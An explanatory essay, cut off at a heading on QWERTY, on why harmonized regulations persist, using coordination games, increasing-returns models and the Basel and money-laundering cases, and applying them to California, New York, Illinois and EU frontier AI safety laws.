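# Why harmonized regulation resists change: coordination, increasing returns and policy diffusion, applied to frontier AI rules

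## What harmonized regulation is, and four reasons a rule stays unchanged

Regulation is harmonized when several jurisdictions have the same rules, or rules similar enough that one way of complying satisfies all of them. A jurisdiction is any body that can make law for a territory, such as a US state, a country or the European Union. Rules on food labels, vehicle safety and contracts are older examples. A recent example is the regulation of frontier AI, the usual name for the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since September 2025, California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws that follow a common pattern and impose safety duties on the companies developing these models. The European Union has its own, overlapping duties.

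Once several jurisdictions share a rule, it often becomes hard to change. Explanations tend to conflate why a rule spreads with why it stays, but the reasons can differ. A state may copy its neighbour's statute because drafting is slow and the neighbour's text is free to use, then keep it twenty years later because every firm in the region has designed its forms to comply with it.

Harmonization is related to convergence and policy diffusion. Convergence is an outcome in which rules or practices grow more alike, whatever the cause. Policy diffusion is a process in which one government's policy choice influences another's through learning, competition, pressure or imitation. If two coastal states tighten their building codes after the same hurricane and neither reads the other's draft, the codes converge without diffusion. Diffusion can also lead to different policies, as when a state sees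 its neighbour's ban on a product fail and levies a tax instead. Harmonization can happen without diffusion too, as when Congress sets one standard for all fifty states and no state has borrowed from another.

Rules can also converge without being harmonized. Two states may bring their emission limits very close together but still prescribe different test equipment, so a manufacturer has to run every test twice. Harmonization depends on whether a single way of complying satisfies both rules, and sometimes no such way exists. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a Washington panel in December 2026, the trade-group head Matt Schruers pointed to online safety laws that require a service to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information it could use to do so. Most differences between rules are milder than this.

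### Frontier AI rules to December 2026

The frontier AI rules share one central device, the frontier safety framework. This is a developer's document stating which severe risks it tests for, at what thresholds, and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. The main rules, by the date from which they apply:

- 21 May 2024: the Seoul commitments. Sixteen AI companies promised to publish a framework, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*; more joined by February 2025, as the British government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records. The promise is voluntary.
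- 2 August 2025: the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. They bind anyone who places such a model on the EU market. Above 10²⁵ training operations (single arithmetic steps) the Act presumes "systemic risk", and the provider must also evaluate the model, mitigate the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 gives companies a way to show compliance, and signatories to its safety chapter write and follow a framework. Under the Act as adopted, the European Commission can fine providers from 2 August 2026.
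- 1 January 2026: California's SB 53. It binds developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, who must publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must also write, publish and follow a framework.
- 1 January 2027: New York's RAISE Act. It has the same thresholds and the same framework duty, but a 72-hour deadline for incidents. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the state and pay a share of the regulator's costs.
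- 1 January 2027: Illinois' SB 315. It follows the California and New York pattern and adds a yearly compliance audit by an independent third party for developers above $500 million in revenue. The audit and certain other duties wait until 1 January 2028.

The Illinois dates come from Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, which differ on whether Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 or 7 July 2026. New York opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), and its Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit a week later, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

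No federal statute displaces these state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists the attempts so far as an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, to override only state laws less stringent than itself, according to a Politico report summarized in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

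Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as using "the same core regulatory template", and their texts support this. The California statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten matters that a framework must cover, including capability thresholds, mitigations, the security of model weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the risks of using a model inside the company. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the same ten in the same order, nearly word for word. Both laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident involving, for instance, a biological weapon or a model that evades its developer's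 control. The opening definition, of a corporate "affiliate", is identical in the California and New York laws and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

The differences between the state laws are small. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" the ten matters, while New York requires a description "in detail" of how it "handles" them. A document thorough enough for New York should satisfy California. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. Both states require a summary of internal-use risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule, which the developer specifies in California and the regulator must agree to in New York. California has no equivalent of New York's registration or Illinois' audit, but it doesn't forbid anything they require. The state laws are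 therefore harmonized in the loose sense that a developer could satisfy all three with one compliance programme built to the strictest version of each duty, though it would still send its paperwork to separate agencies.

New York harmonized its rules with California's partly by amending its RAISE Act. The first version defined large developers by computing power and set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amended version adopted California's revenue threshold and cut those maximums to $1 million and $3 million, compared with California's cap of $1 million per violation. The remaining difference hardly matters for harmonization, because developers must comply with the duties whatever the fine for breaking them.

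The European rules differ more. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the EU AI Act with the California and New York laws as rules that make developers assess and disclose how they manage risk, and at that general level they are alike. But the EU's compute threshold for its heavier duties is ten times lower than the states', so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is subject to those duties but to neither state law. The state laws also require a developer to publish its framework on its website, with redactions where it can justify them. Signatories of the EU Code give their frameworks to the Commission's AI Office and must publish a summary only where that helps to assess or reduce the risk.

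### Why a rule stays as it is

If all these rules are unchanged in 2032, there are at least four possible explanations, which have little to do with one another.

One reason a rule stays unchanged is that it may still be the best available. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations, for example, may still identify the developers worth regulating. From 1 January 2027, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review each year whether the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer still fit, and to recommend changes to the legislature. If the department keeps finding that they fit, and the legislature leaves them alone, the rule's merit is enough to explain why it hasn't changed. A state's own switching costs belong in the same category. Legislators who would write a different rule if they were starting afresh may decide that the improvement isn't worth retraining staff and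 reissuing forms. They could decide this even if no other state had the rule.

A rule can also stay unchanged through inertia. A bill must pass several veto points, where one committee, chamber or governor can stop it, and a legislature has limited time for laws that nobody is pressing it to change. California's department can only recommend changes, so if the legislature is busy with other matters, the old definition stands, whatever anyone thinks of it. The record so far gives this explanation little support, though. New York repealed the RAISE Act it had enacted in 2025 and replaced it with a new text, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026. In May 2026, Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed a lighter, notice-based replacement for the state's broader 2024 AI law, before any court had ruled on the suits against it, according to Broadband Breakfast. Legislatures can evidently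 move fast on AI. But both changes came early, and New York's cut penalties while Colorado's, in the view of the privacy group EPIC, removed important safety and testing requirements. They are therefore poor evidence of how easily a state could tighten a rule that has been in force for six years.

A third possibility is that somebody profits from the rule and defends it. From 2028, Illinois developers must hire auditors, who would lose business if the legislature dropped the requirement. Large developers might defend the rule too. According to SB 53's findings, the major companies had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, while not all developers reported consistently. A law that requires what a company already does is a small burden on that company and a larger one on a rival that doesn't do it. This shows only that a motive exists. Lobbying records would be needed to show whether any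 company acts on it.

None of these three explanations depends on other jurisdictions having the same rule. A state with a unique rule could keep it because the rule is good, because the legislature is slow, or because someone with influence likes it.

The last reason is that a state faces disadvantages if it drops a shared rule on its own, and this is the only reason specific to harmonization. Suppose California decided that frameworks were useless and wanted to replace them with tests run by the government. If New York and Illinois still required frameworks, developers would have to keep writing them for those two states and also take California's tests. The companies would pay for the tests without saving anything on frameworks, and they would object in Sacramento. They might release models later in California, or not at all. California would also lose the ability to compare its developers'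 documents with those filed elsewhere. If the other two states had no such rule, these disadvantages would disappear, but the other three reasons (merit, inertia and the rule's defenders) would still apply.

The size of these costs is debatable. At the December panel, Schruers, whose association represents technology companies, argued that inconsistent requirements burden smaller businesses most and could lead some services to withdraw from states where compliance becomes too difficult. The argument applies poorly to frontier rules, because the framework duty binds only developers with more than $500 million in revenue, for whom a second document is a minor expense. If leaving a frontier AI rule is costly, the burden on small firms is unlikely to be the reason.

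### A test for the cost of leaving alone

One question separates this last explanation from the others: would a jurisdiction that prefers another rule adopt it if the others did so too?

Whether a jurisdiction would change its rule once others had changed theirs depends on why the rule has lasted. If the jurisdiction keeps the rule on its merits, the question does not arise, because it prefers the rule it has. If the cause is inertia, it would not change. A committee in Sacramento that is stalling a bill will stall it just as long after Albany passes the same one. If the rule survives because people who benefit from it defend it, changes elsewhere would mostly make no difference, since an auditor's income in Illinois does not depend on what California does. If the obstacle is the cost of differing from other jurisdictions, it would change, because once the others have moved, adopting the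 new rule no longer makes it different from them.

In the question, "if the others did so too" means that the others have already changed their rules and the jurisdiction is free to follow or not. This separates two kinds of state. One may want strict rules everywhere but hope to attract developers by being the lax exception. It would sign a joint agreement, but if its neighbours had already turned strict, it would rather stay lax, because it is competing for business. The other is held back by the drawbacks of having a different rule from its neighbours. It would follow them without a binding agreement, and moving alone would put it at a disadvantage even if the new rule were looser than the old.

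Asking whether a state would change its rule if others did also requires holding its preferences fixed. If Illinois' audits turn up serious failings and California then adopts audits too, California may have preferred audits all along and been waiting for another state to move, or it may have come to prefer them only after learning from Illinois that they work. The second case is policy diffusion, which doesn't explain what kept the old rule in place.

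Lobbying is hard to classify because legislators often hear about the cost of differing from lobbyists, which makes it look like defence by those who profit. The test is whether the objection would remain if all jurisdictions changed together. "Preemption for its own sake is not really an objective", Schruers told the panel; he wanted a harmonized national approach. If we take him at his word, a trade group like his would drop its objection to a new rule once every state had it, while a company that dislikes the rule's content would still object.

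The test is hard to apply to real events because it depends on something that did not happen. If California had also set $30 million penalties, New York would have kept its own if the trouble was being out of step with California, but not if Hochul simply thought the figure too high. The amendment fits either explanation. Statements by legislators are of limited help. Daniel Didech, an Illinois state representative, said that a robust federal rule would be preferable to a patchwork of fifty state laws, as CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* reports. His statement shows a wish for one common rule, but not whether Illinois would have chosen a different rule if other states had adopted it too.

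Laws sometimes show why a rule has stayed unchanged. Oregon's legislators preferred year-round daylight saving time but would not adopt it alone, so in 2019 they passed a law that would put most of the state on it once California and Washington did the same and Congress allowed it.

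## Coordination games, in which no jurisdiction gains by moving alone

Game theorists call a situation like Oregon's a coordination game, in which each party does best by making the same choice as the others.

The main tool for analysing coordination games is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices that no party would abandon on its own so long as the others stick to theirs. In a two-player table of payoffs, a cell is an equilibrium if neither player would do better by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium need not be good for the players. Two neighbouring states can both dislike a rule they share and still be at an equilibrium, because each would be worse off if it alone abandoned the rule.

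### Four games that two regulators might be playing

In these tables, jurisdictions A and B each choose between two rules. The first number in a cell is A's payoff and the second is B's, and "stable" marks a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose A and B need a file format for incident reports and neither cares which. This is pure coordination.

| | B: format X | B: format Y |
|---|---|---|
| A: format X | 1, 1 (stable) | 0, 0 |
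| A: format Y | 0, 0 | 1, 1 (stable) |

Once both regulators use format X, nobody has to enforce the rule, because a regulator that switches alone loses 1. Neither regulator gains more from one format than from the other, so the only difficulty is choosing the same one. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the example of two friends who lose each other in New York and can't communicate. To meet, they need a focal point, a place such as Grand Central Station that each expects the other to think of.

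The stag hunt, also called the assurance game, is harder. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. Ahdieh (2015), in *Coordination and Conflict*, a defence of informal networks of financial regulators, sees the same structure in insider trading, where a regulator may be willing to prosecute only if its counterparts abroad do so too. With his payoffs, the table is:

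| | B: strict | B: lax |
|---|---|---|
| A: strict | 4, 4 (stable) | −1, 1 |
| A: lax | 1, −1 | 1, 1 (stable) |

When both regulators are strict or both are lax, neither gains by changing alone. Relaxing alone cuts a regulator's payoff from 4 to 1, and turning strict alone cuts it from 1 to −1. Both can therefore stay lax even though both would gain by turning strict together. If A thinks B will turn strict with probability p, A's expected payoff is 4p − (1 − p) from strictness and 1 from laxity, so A should turn strict only if p is above 40%.

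In the battle of the sexes, a couple want to spend the evening together, but she prefers the ballet and he prefers boxing. Two countries face the same problem when they choose between their accounting standards.

| | B: A's standard | B: B's standard |
|---|---|---|
| A: A's standard | 5, 3 (stable) | 1, 1 |
| A: B's standard | −1, −1 | 3, 5 (stable) |

Here too a common standard enforces itself once it exists, but each side gains more if that standard is its own. If both use A's standard, B earns 3. B would earn 5 if both used its standard, but only 1 if it switched alone. Stephen Krasner, in a 1991 essay on global communications, argued that governments dividing up the radio spectrum were in this position. They disagreed over which point to choose on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes at which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. In his account, power decided the choice, and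 the rules changed when power shifted. Such a rule can therefore withstand every unilateral departure for decades and still give way once the disadvantaged side becomes the larger market.

The prisoner's dilemma looks similar and isn't a coordination game at all.

| | B: strict | B: lax |
|---|---|---|
| A: strict | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A: lax | 4, 0 | 1, 1 (stable) |

In a prisoner's dilemma, two states both prefer mutual strictness to mutual laxity, but each does better by being lax whatever the other does. A state that wants strict rules everywhere except at home is in this position. An agreement to be strict will not hold unless someone defines cheating, watches for it and punishes it, or the states deal with each other often enough that each fears retaliation.

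International relations scholars began to emphasize this difference in the 1980s. Duncan Snidal's *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma* (1985) objected to treating the dilemma as the whole problem of cooperation, since some cooperation problems have very different properties. James Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) noted that earlier writers had considered coordination the easier case, but argued that the longer governments expect to live under a rule, the harder they bargain over which rule it will be. That fits the battle of the sexes, where governments have reason to fight over the initial choice because the rule, once chosen, is easy to keep.

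### Ten jurisdictions and a better rule

With more players, the gain from moving depends on how many have already moved. Say ten jurisdictions share an old rule, O, which is worth 5 to each. A new rule, N, is worth 8. Each jurisdiction also gains 1 for every other jurisdiction with the same rule, which represents the benefits of matching, such as firms' savings on compliance. Under O, everyone has 5 + 9 = 14. A jurisdiction that moves alone gets 8. If all ten move, each gets 8 + 9 = 17.

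All ten jurisdictions want N, but none gains by moving first. If k of the other nine have moved, staying gives a jurisdiction a payoff of 5 + (9 − k) and moving gives it 8 + k, so moving is better once k is above 3.

| Others that have moved to N | Payoff from staying with O | Payoff from moving to N |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 8 |
| 3 | 11 | 11 |
| 4 | 10 | 12 |
| 6 | 8 | 14 |
| 9 | 5 | 17 |

Four movers are therefore enough to get everyone else to follow. Until the others do, however, each of the four gets a payoff of only 11, down from 14. Without followers, a bloc needs seven members to match the old payoff and eight to beat it, so a bloc of four to seven gains only if others join.

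The trap depends heavily on the size of the bonus and the number of jurisdictions. If the bonus were 0.3 instead of 1, staying would give 7.7 and moving alone 8, so jurisdictions would abandon the old rule without coordinating. Having fewer partners has the same effect. Three American states have enacted frontier AI laws on the common pattern. With three jurisdictions and a bonus of 1, staying gives 7 and moving alone still gives 8. A jurisdiction keeps the bonus if complying with its new rule also satisfies the old one, as with New York's shorter deadline for incident reports.

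Ten governments that each get 14 under O could each get 17 if they all adopted N, but they may fail to switch. The economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner studied the same problem for industrial standards in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985). They called the failure to leave an inferior standard excess inertia, and showed that it disappears if firms with the same preferences decide one after another and know one another's payoffs. The proof works backwards from the last to decide. Once nine governments have adopted N, the tenth gets 17 by joining and 5 by staying with O, so it joins. The ninth knows this and can count on 17, so it joins too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier government, so the first adopts N knowing that the other nine will follow. If all ten had to choose at the same time without talking, everyone staying with O would still be an equilibrium.

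Incomplete information brings the inertia back. In Farrell and Saloner's model of two firms, each knows only how much it wants the change itself. A very keen firm switches at once, while a moderately keen one waits and follows only if the other has switched. Two moderately keen firms therefore wait for each other and keep a standard that both would like to drop. As a simple version for the ten jurisdictions, suppose a leader thinks that everyone will follow with probability p and that otherwise nobody will. Going first is then worth 17p + 8(1 − p), which exceeds 14 only when p is above two thirds. If all ten governments favoured N but each put the odds at 60%, none would move. Farrell and Saloner found that even non-binding talk removes the inertia when both sides want the change, though it can make matters worse when one side opposes a change that would be good on balance.

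*Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986) drops the uncertainty about preferences and adds users who have already bought the old technology. The first adopters of a new technology have few others to match, and they bear most of the burden of incompatibility until more arrive. Newcomers may then pick the old technology even when everyone's preferences are known. The opposite mistake is also possible, with early adopters tipping the market and stranding everyone who owns the old equipment. This model fits governments less well than firms, because a legislature can repeal a statute when it has the votes, while a company that has built its procedures around the statute is much more like the owner of an old machine.

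H. Peyton Young's *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993) models players who mostly respond to what others have recently done but occasionally choose at random. Over the very long run, these random choices upset every convention, but some conventions take more of them to upset than others. As random choices become rarer, the population spends nearly all its time at the convention that is hardest to upset. With two players and two choices, that is the convention a player would pick if the other were equally likely to make either choice, which is not necessarily the one with the highest payoff.

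In the ten-jurisdiction example, Young's criterion favors the better rule, since four chance moves are enough to tip the group from O to N and it takes seven to tip it back. In the stag hunt, the criterion can favor the worse outcome. If the lone strict regulator lost 6 instead of 1, a regulator would need a better than 70% chance that the other would be strict before choosing strictness itself, and the criterion would favor lax rules even though mutual strictness has four times the payoff. Even when the criterion favors the better rule, the change could take generations, because four of ten legislatures would have to move independently by chance. A disaster that hits many of them at once is a more plausible trigger.

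### Sweden's roads and the Basel accords

Choosing which side of the road to drive on is a pure coordination game. Sweden switched from the left to the right on 3 September 1967. No driver could safely have switched early, so parliament set one date for everyone. This was the joint move in the example, made by decree.

Coordination only partly explains why Sweden kept driving on the left. About 83% of voters rejected the change in a 1955 referendum, so for years the rule survived largely because Swedes preferred it. Sweden also did not move alone when it switched, since it was joining Norway, Denmark and Finland, which already drove on the right. The case shows that an authority with power over every player can quickly change a self-enforcing rule, but ten sovereign jurisdictions have no such authority.

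The Basel accords are a better test because their players are governments. They set the minimum capital (roughly, its own funds) that a bank must hold against its loans and other risky assets. Simmons (2001), in *The International Politics of Harmonization*, traces the first accord to American regulators' alarm over the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. The Federal Reserve and the Bank of England agreed on a common approach. By some accounts, Japan, Germany and France accepted it with small changes because they feared their banks might otherwise fall short of the standards in New York and London. The central bankers of the G-10, a group of large economies, adopted guidelines in December 1987.

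The rule then spread to many countries that had no obligation to adopt it. In a survey that Simmons cites, all 129 countries had some capital requirement by 1994, and 92% reported a risk-weighted approach like Basel's. Bernard Fraser, governor of Australia's central bank, explained in 1995 that a country that held back risked having its banks look inferior to their competitors. Avoiding that risk was in effect a matching bonus for adopting the same rule as other countries.

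The Basel bank capital rules show that coordination alone doesn't make rules immovable. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which has existed since 1974, issued its first accord in 1988, added charges for market risk in the 1990s, issued a second accord in 2004 and a third from 2010, and revised the third in 2017. By publishing a new text with a common start date, a committee replaces the choice between payoffs of 14 and 8 with a choice between 14 and 17. However, the Basel Committee can't compel anyone to adopt its rules. Pierre-Hugues Verdier, a law professor, attributed the first accord's failings to the committee's inability to enforce it, and the United States applied the second only to its largest banks. The third came straight after a financial crisis, which may deserve more of the credit than the committee.

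Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, is unimpressed by the revisions. Her 2014 article *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* argues that harmonization spreads a regulatory mistake to every country that adopts the rule. The 1988 Basel accord gave home mortgages half the risk weight of corporate loans, so a bank had to hold $4 of capital against $100 of mortgages but $8 against $100 of corporate loans. Banks in many countries therefore had the same reason to buy the same assets. Because nearly everyone followed one rule, there was also little evidence of how another would have performed, and correcting an error meant renegotiating with the whole group. Romano proposed keeping Basel but letting countries depart from it, subject to review by their peers.

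One reply is that one country's bad capital rules can harm others. By Simmons' figures, interbank claims averaged about 58% of total assets at banks in countries reporting to the Bank for International Settlements between 1983 and 1997, so a country that experiments with low capital requirements exposes its neighbours to risk. Peer review of departures is meant to catch dangerous experiments, but reviewers would have to recognize the danger in advance, and they missed it in their own rule. A second reply is that Basel sets a minimum, so any country could have demanded more capital. But a country had little reason to work out its own risk weights while all its neighbours used the same ones. Romano makes a strong case that errors become common to all, but a weaker one that they are slow to correct. The committee agreed a new accord within about two years of the crisis, and it is hard to say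 how fast dozens of separate regulators would have learned the same lesson.

### When regulators do not want to match

Simmons' study is a good reason to doubt the assumption so far that jurisdictions always want the same rule. In her account, a dominant financial centre, in practice the United States with Britain beside it, changes its rules for domestic reasons. Other regulators then have an incentive to copy the change, do the opposite, or ignore it. Copying resembles a coordination game, and her example is bank capital. Doing the opposite resembles a prisoner's dilemma.

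Money laundering is her example of resistance. In 1986 the United States was the only country that treated it as a crime. Places that sold banking secrecy had a strong incentive to hold out, and bankers in Liechtenstein thought even mild duties to report suspicious customers threatened the country's competitiveness. The United States passed a law threatening to shut uncooperative foreign banks out of its clearing system, but it achieved little. The Financial Action Task Force worked better. The rich countries of the OECD set it up in 1989 to review one another's laws and embarrass countries that lagged behind. Turkey, for several years the only member without a money-laundering offence, changed its laws under that pressure.

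In the ten-jurisdiction example, this makes the bonus negative for any jurisdiction that follows the rule. Each additional strict country leaves fewer rivals selling secrecy, so the reward for being lax rises. Such a rule becomes more tempting to leave as it spreads, and if it lasts, it is because pressure from the strict countries keeps it in place. From outside, a harmonized rule that needs constant enforcement can look as settled as one that needs none.

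Simmons also drops the assumption that the players are equals. In her account, most financial harmonization in the 1980s and 1990s came from decisions by the dominant centres, and smaller countries adjusted to a choice they might have preferred nobody to make. Suppose matching one large jurisdiction is worth 6, and matching each of the others is still worth 1. If the large one moves to N, a small one gets 5 + 8 = 13 by staying and 8 + 6 = 14 by following, so the large jurisdiction's move is enough to make the whole group switch. Harmonization then constrains the small jurisdictions far more than the large one, and whether a shared rule lasts depends mainly on whether its biggest adopter still wants it.

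Ahdieh's article replies to this sort of objection, though he is answering Verdier and another law professor, Chris Brummer, who argued that networks of regulators are of little use once national interests diverge. He argues that conflict and coordination often occur together. In the battle of the sexes game, the players disagree about the rule and may bluff or even lie to get their way, but they still prefer a common rule to separate ones. Even offshore financial centres, he argues, want to attract business within the international markets, not cut themselves off from them. Once a standard is settled, few regulators have a reason to abandon it, and they compete within it instead. He lists lock-in at an inferior rule among the ways coordination can fail.

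Ahdieh's logic is right, but it applies to fewer cases than his argument needs. He also counts chicken as a coordination game. In chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and the stable outcomes are those in which one swerves and the other does not. The game may describe two regulators who both claim the same case, but it cannot explain why they would keep the same rule, because in its stable outcomes the players make opposite choices. Ahdieh also concedes that sharp enough conflict can turn the payoffs into a prisoner's dilemma. Whether it has done so must be checked for each rule, and Simmons' evidence suggests that it had for money laundering.

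Simmons and Ahdieh both expected accounting standards to converge, but neither prediction has fully held. Simmons saw companies drifting towards American rules because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, required them of any firm listed on an American exchange. The rules differed enough that when Daimler-Benz restated its 1993 accounts on the American basis, a profit of 615 million marks became a loss of 1.8 billion. The European Union instead required its listed companies to use international standards from 2005. Ten years after Simmons, Ahdieh read the SEC's conduct as a gradual embrace of those standards after long resistance. The SEC did stop making foreign companies that use them restate their accounts, but it has kept American companies on American rules. In the battle of the sexes, this is the outcome where each side uses its own standard, which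 should be unstable. It has lasted because the players are large. Each bloc has enough companies and investors to get most of the benefit of a common standard at home, and the further gain from matching the other bloc has not been worth the cost of switching.

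## Increasing returns and the rising cost of leaving an early rule

The cost of replacing a real rule grows over time, whereas the payoffs in a coordination game stay fixed. After forty years with one accounting standard, a country has trained its accountants, auditors and regulators on it, so replacing it costs far more than it would have in the second year. Economists speak of increasing returns when each step along a path makes the next step along it more attractive than the alternatives. Political scientists use the idea to explain why some early choices last after the reasons for them are gone.

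### Arthur's model

The economist W. Brian Arthur gave the idea its standard form. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), he imagined an island with new cars and no rule about which side of the road to use. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, the other drivers choose it too.

In the formal model, technologies A and B compete to replace an obsolete one. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, each choosing when their old machine wears out and keeping that choice. Half are type R, who prefer A, and half are type S, who prefer B. Each adopter gets a base value plus a gain for every earlier adopter of the same technology.

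| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | a_R + r·n_A | b_R + r·n_B |
| Type S | a_S + s·n_A | b_S + s·n_B |

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers who have already chosen A and B, and r and s are what one more of them is worth to each type. An S-type goes against its own taste and picks A when a_S + s·n_A is greater than b_S + s·n_B. Rearranged, the condition is

n_A − n_B > (b_S − a_S) / s.

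The lead that A needs is therefore the S-type's preference for B divided by the gain per adopter. Say an S-type values B at 10 and A at 8, a preference of 2, and gains 0.5 from each earlier adopter. The threshold is 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4. If six adopters have already chosen B, the next S-type faces these payoffs:

| Earlier adopters of A | A's lead | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 11 | 13 |
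| 8 | 2 | 12 | 13 |
| 10 | 4 | 13 | 13 |
| 11 | 5 | 13.5 | 13 |
| 30 | 24 | 23 | 13 |

When A leads by four, an S-type is indifferent between A and B. When A leads by five, the S-type picks A, which lengthens the lead, so everyone after that picks A too. If R-types have the mirror-image payoffs, they switch to B once B leads by five. Until one side leads by five, A's lead rises by one with each R-type and falls by one with each S-type, like a tally of coin tosses. If indifferent adopters stick to their own taste, one side takes 25 arrivals on average to reach a lead of five. The first arrival raises its favourite's chance of winning from 50% to 60%.

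Arthur found that this process is unpredictable, inflexible and non-ergodic. It is unpredictable because someone who knows all the payoffs but not the order in which adopters arrive can tell that one technology will take the market, but not which. It is inflexible because small taxes and subsidies stop working once the lead is large. With A five ahead, a subsidy just above 0.5 wins the next S-type back to B, but with A 24 ahead, it takes more than 10. It is non-ergodic because small early accidents don't average out. Under constant or diminishing returns they do, and each technology ends up with half the market regardless of who came first.

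The process can also be inefficient. The economic historian Douglas Puffert reproduces Arthur's example in a survey of path dependence. All adopters are alike and choose between two options, A and B. A is worth 10 to its first user and 0.1 more for each earlier adopter, while B starts at 4 and gains 0.3. The first adopter chooses A, and so does everyone after, because B's value stays at 4 as long as no one adopts it. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 after the same number.

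In Arthur's model, adopters never reconsider, so lock-in applies only to newcomers and explains why a rule spreads to every later adopter. But legislatures can repeal what they have passed, so suppose states could choose again every year. An S-type state that followed the crowd to A, and now sees it 24 ahead, would lose about 10 points by switching to B, plus another 0.5 for each further state that adopts A. Whether that loss shrinks when other states leave A depends on where the 0.5 comes from. If it comes from matching other states, the loss shrinks as they leave, and the group has a tipping point like the one in the ten-jurisdiction example. If it comes from experience the state has built up at home, their leaving doesn't change the loss.

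### From machines to laws

By the late 1990s political scientists were using "path dependence" for almost any claim that history matters. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, Pierson (2000) restricted the term to self-reinforcing processes, in which the cost of switching to a once plausible alternative rises over time. He took four sources of increasing returns from Arthur's later work on technology and followed the economic historian Douglass North in applying them to institutions.

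Set-up costs are the expense of starting, which a user recovers by carrying on. Learning effects are the skill and the improvements that come with use. Coordination effects are the gains from doing what others do. Adaptive expectations are bets on a winner that help to make it win, and Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, adds that rational guesses about later adopters can make lock-in worse. All four can operate within one state or between several. For a restaurant hygiene code they might look like this:

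| Source | Within one state | Between states |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up costs | The state has built a database and hired inspectors | Several states have paid for a joint inspection service |
| Learning | Inspectors get faster at finding violations | States with the same code share guidance |
| Coordination | Insurers, colleges and landlords all refer to the code | Restaurant chains use one kitchen manual everywhere |
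| Adaptive expectations | Owners refit kitchens because they expect the code to survive the next election | A state picks the code it expects its neighbours to pick |

If every other state dropped the code, the gains from shared manuals and guidance would disappear, and a state that preferred something else would be freer to adopt it. But its database and its inspectors' habits would hold it back as much as before. Set-up costs and learning mostly operate within a single state, while coordination and expectations can operate within a state or between states.

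David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, distinguishes shared expectations from an organization's internal channels and codes. Shared history gives people consistent expectations of one another, so they can coordinate without anyone directing them. An organization's channels and codes are more like durable equipment. A regulator's codes would be just as expensive to replace if no other state had ever used them.

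Pierson thinks politics is especially prone to increasing returns, for four reasons:

- Political action is collective. Joining a party or a campaign pays only if enough others join, so groups that have got over the cost of starting tend to last.
- Institutions are dense. Laws bind people who dislike them, and citizens can't walk away as they would from a bad shop, so they invest in skills and relationships that fit the law.
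- Whoever holds authority can use it to rewrite the rules and gain more authority.
- Politics is complex and opaque. Without anything like prices to show which policy is failing, people fit new evidence to what they already believe.

Each of these can operate inside a single state. Only opacity clearly gets worse with harmonization, because a shared rule leaves no state with a different rule to compare against, as Romano complained of Basel. Pierson adds that politics is poor at correcting mistakes, because competitors rarely drive a bad institution out of business, lawmakers often make laws hard to repeal to bind their successors, and politicians think in election cycles. These points strengthen the explanations based on inertia and on a rule's defenders, but give little support to the idea that a state keeps a rule because its neighbours do.

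Pierson's evidence shows persistence more clearly than its cause. The sociologist Theda Skocpol traced 58 American associations that had at some point enrolled more than 1% of the population (half that for single-sex groups). Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that line for at least five decades and ten were still above it in the late 1990s. But a group might last because its members still like it, and the other 30 had dropped below the line. Pierson concedes that arguments about increasing returns are hard to test because there are many variables and few cases. He also denies that increasing returns make anything permanent. Change continues within limits until something erodes the mechanism that sustains the path.

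Increasing returns within a state also preserve whatever rule it started with, even one that no other state has. North used them to explain why poor countries don't adopt the institutions of rich ones, and Pierson to explain why advanced economies stay so different from one another despite trade. Spain's railways, for example, use a different gauge from France's. Puffert reports that the mismatch has become more expensive as Spain has traded more with the rest of the European Union, but that an estimated conversion cost of $5 billion has kept the old gauge in place. A state's own investments can therefore keep a shared rule in place only after something else has led states to share it.

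### QWERTY and the three degrees

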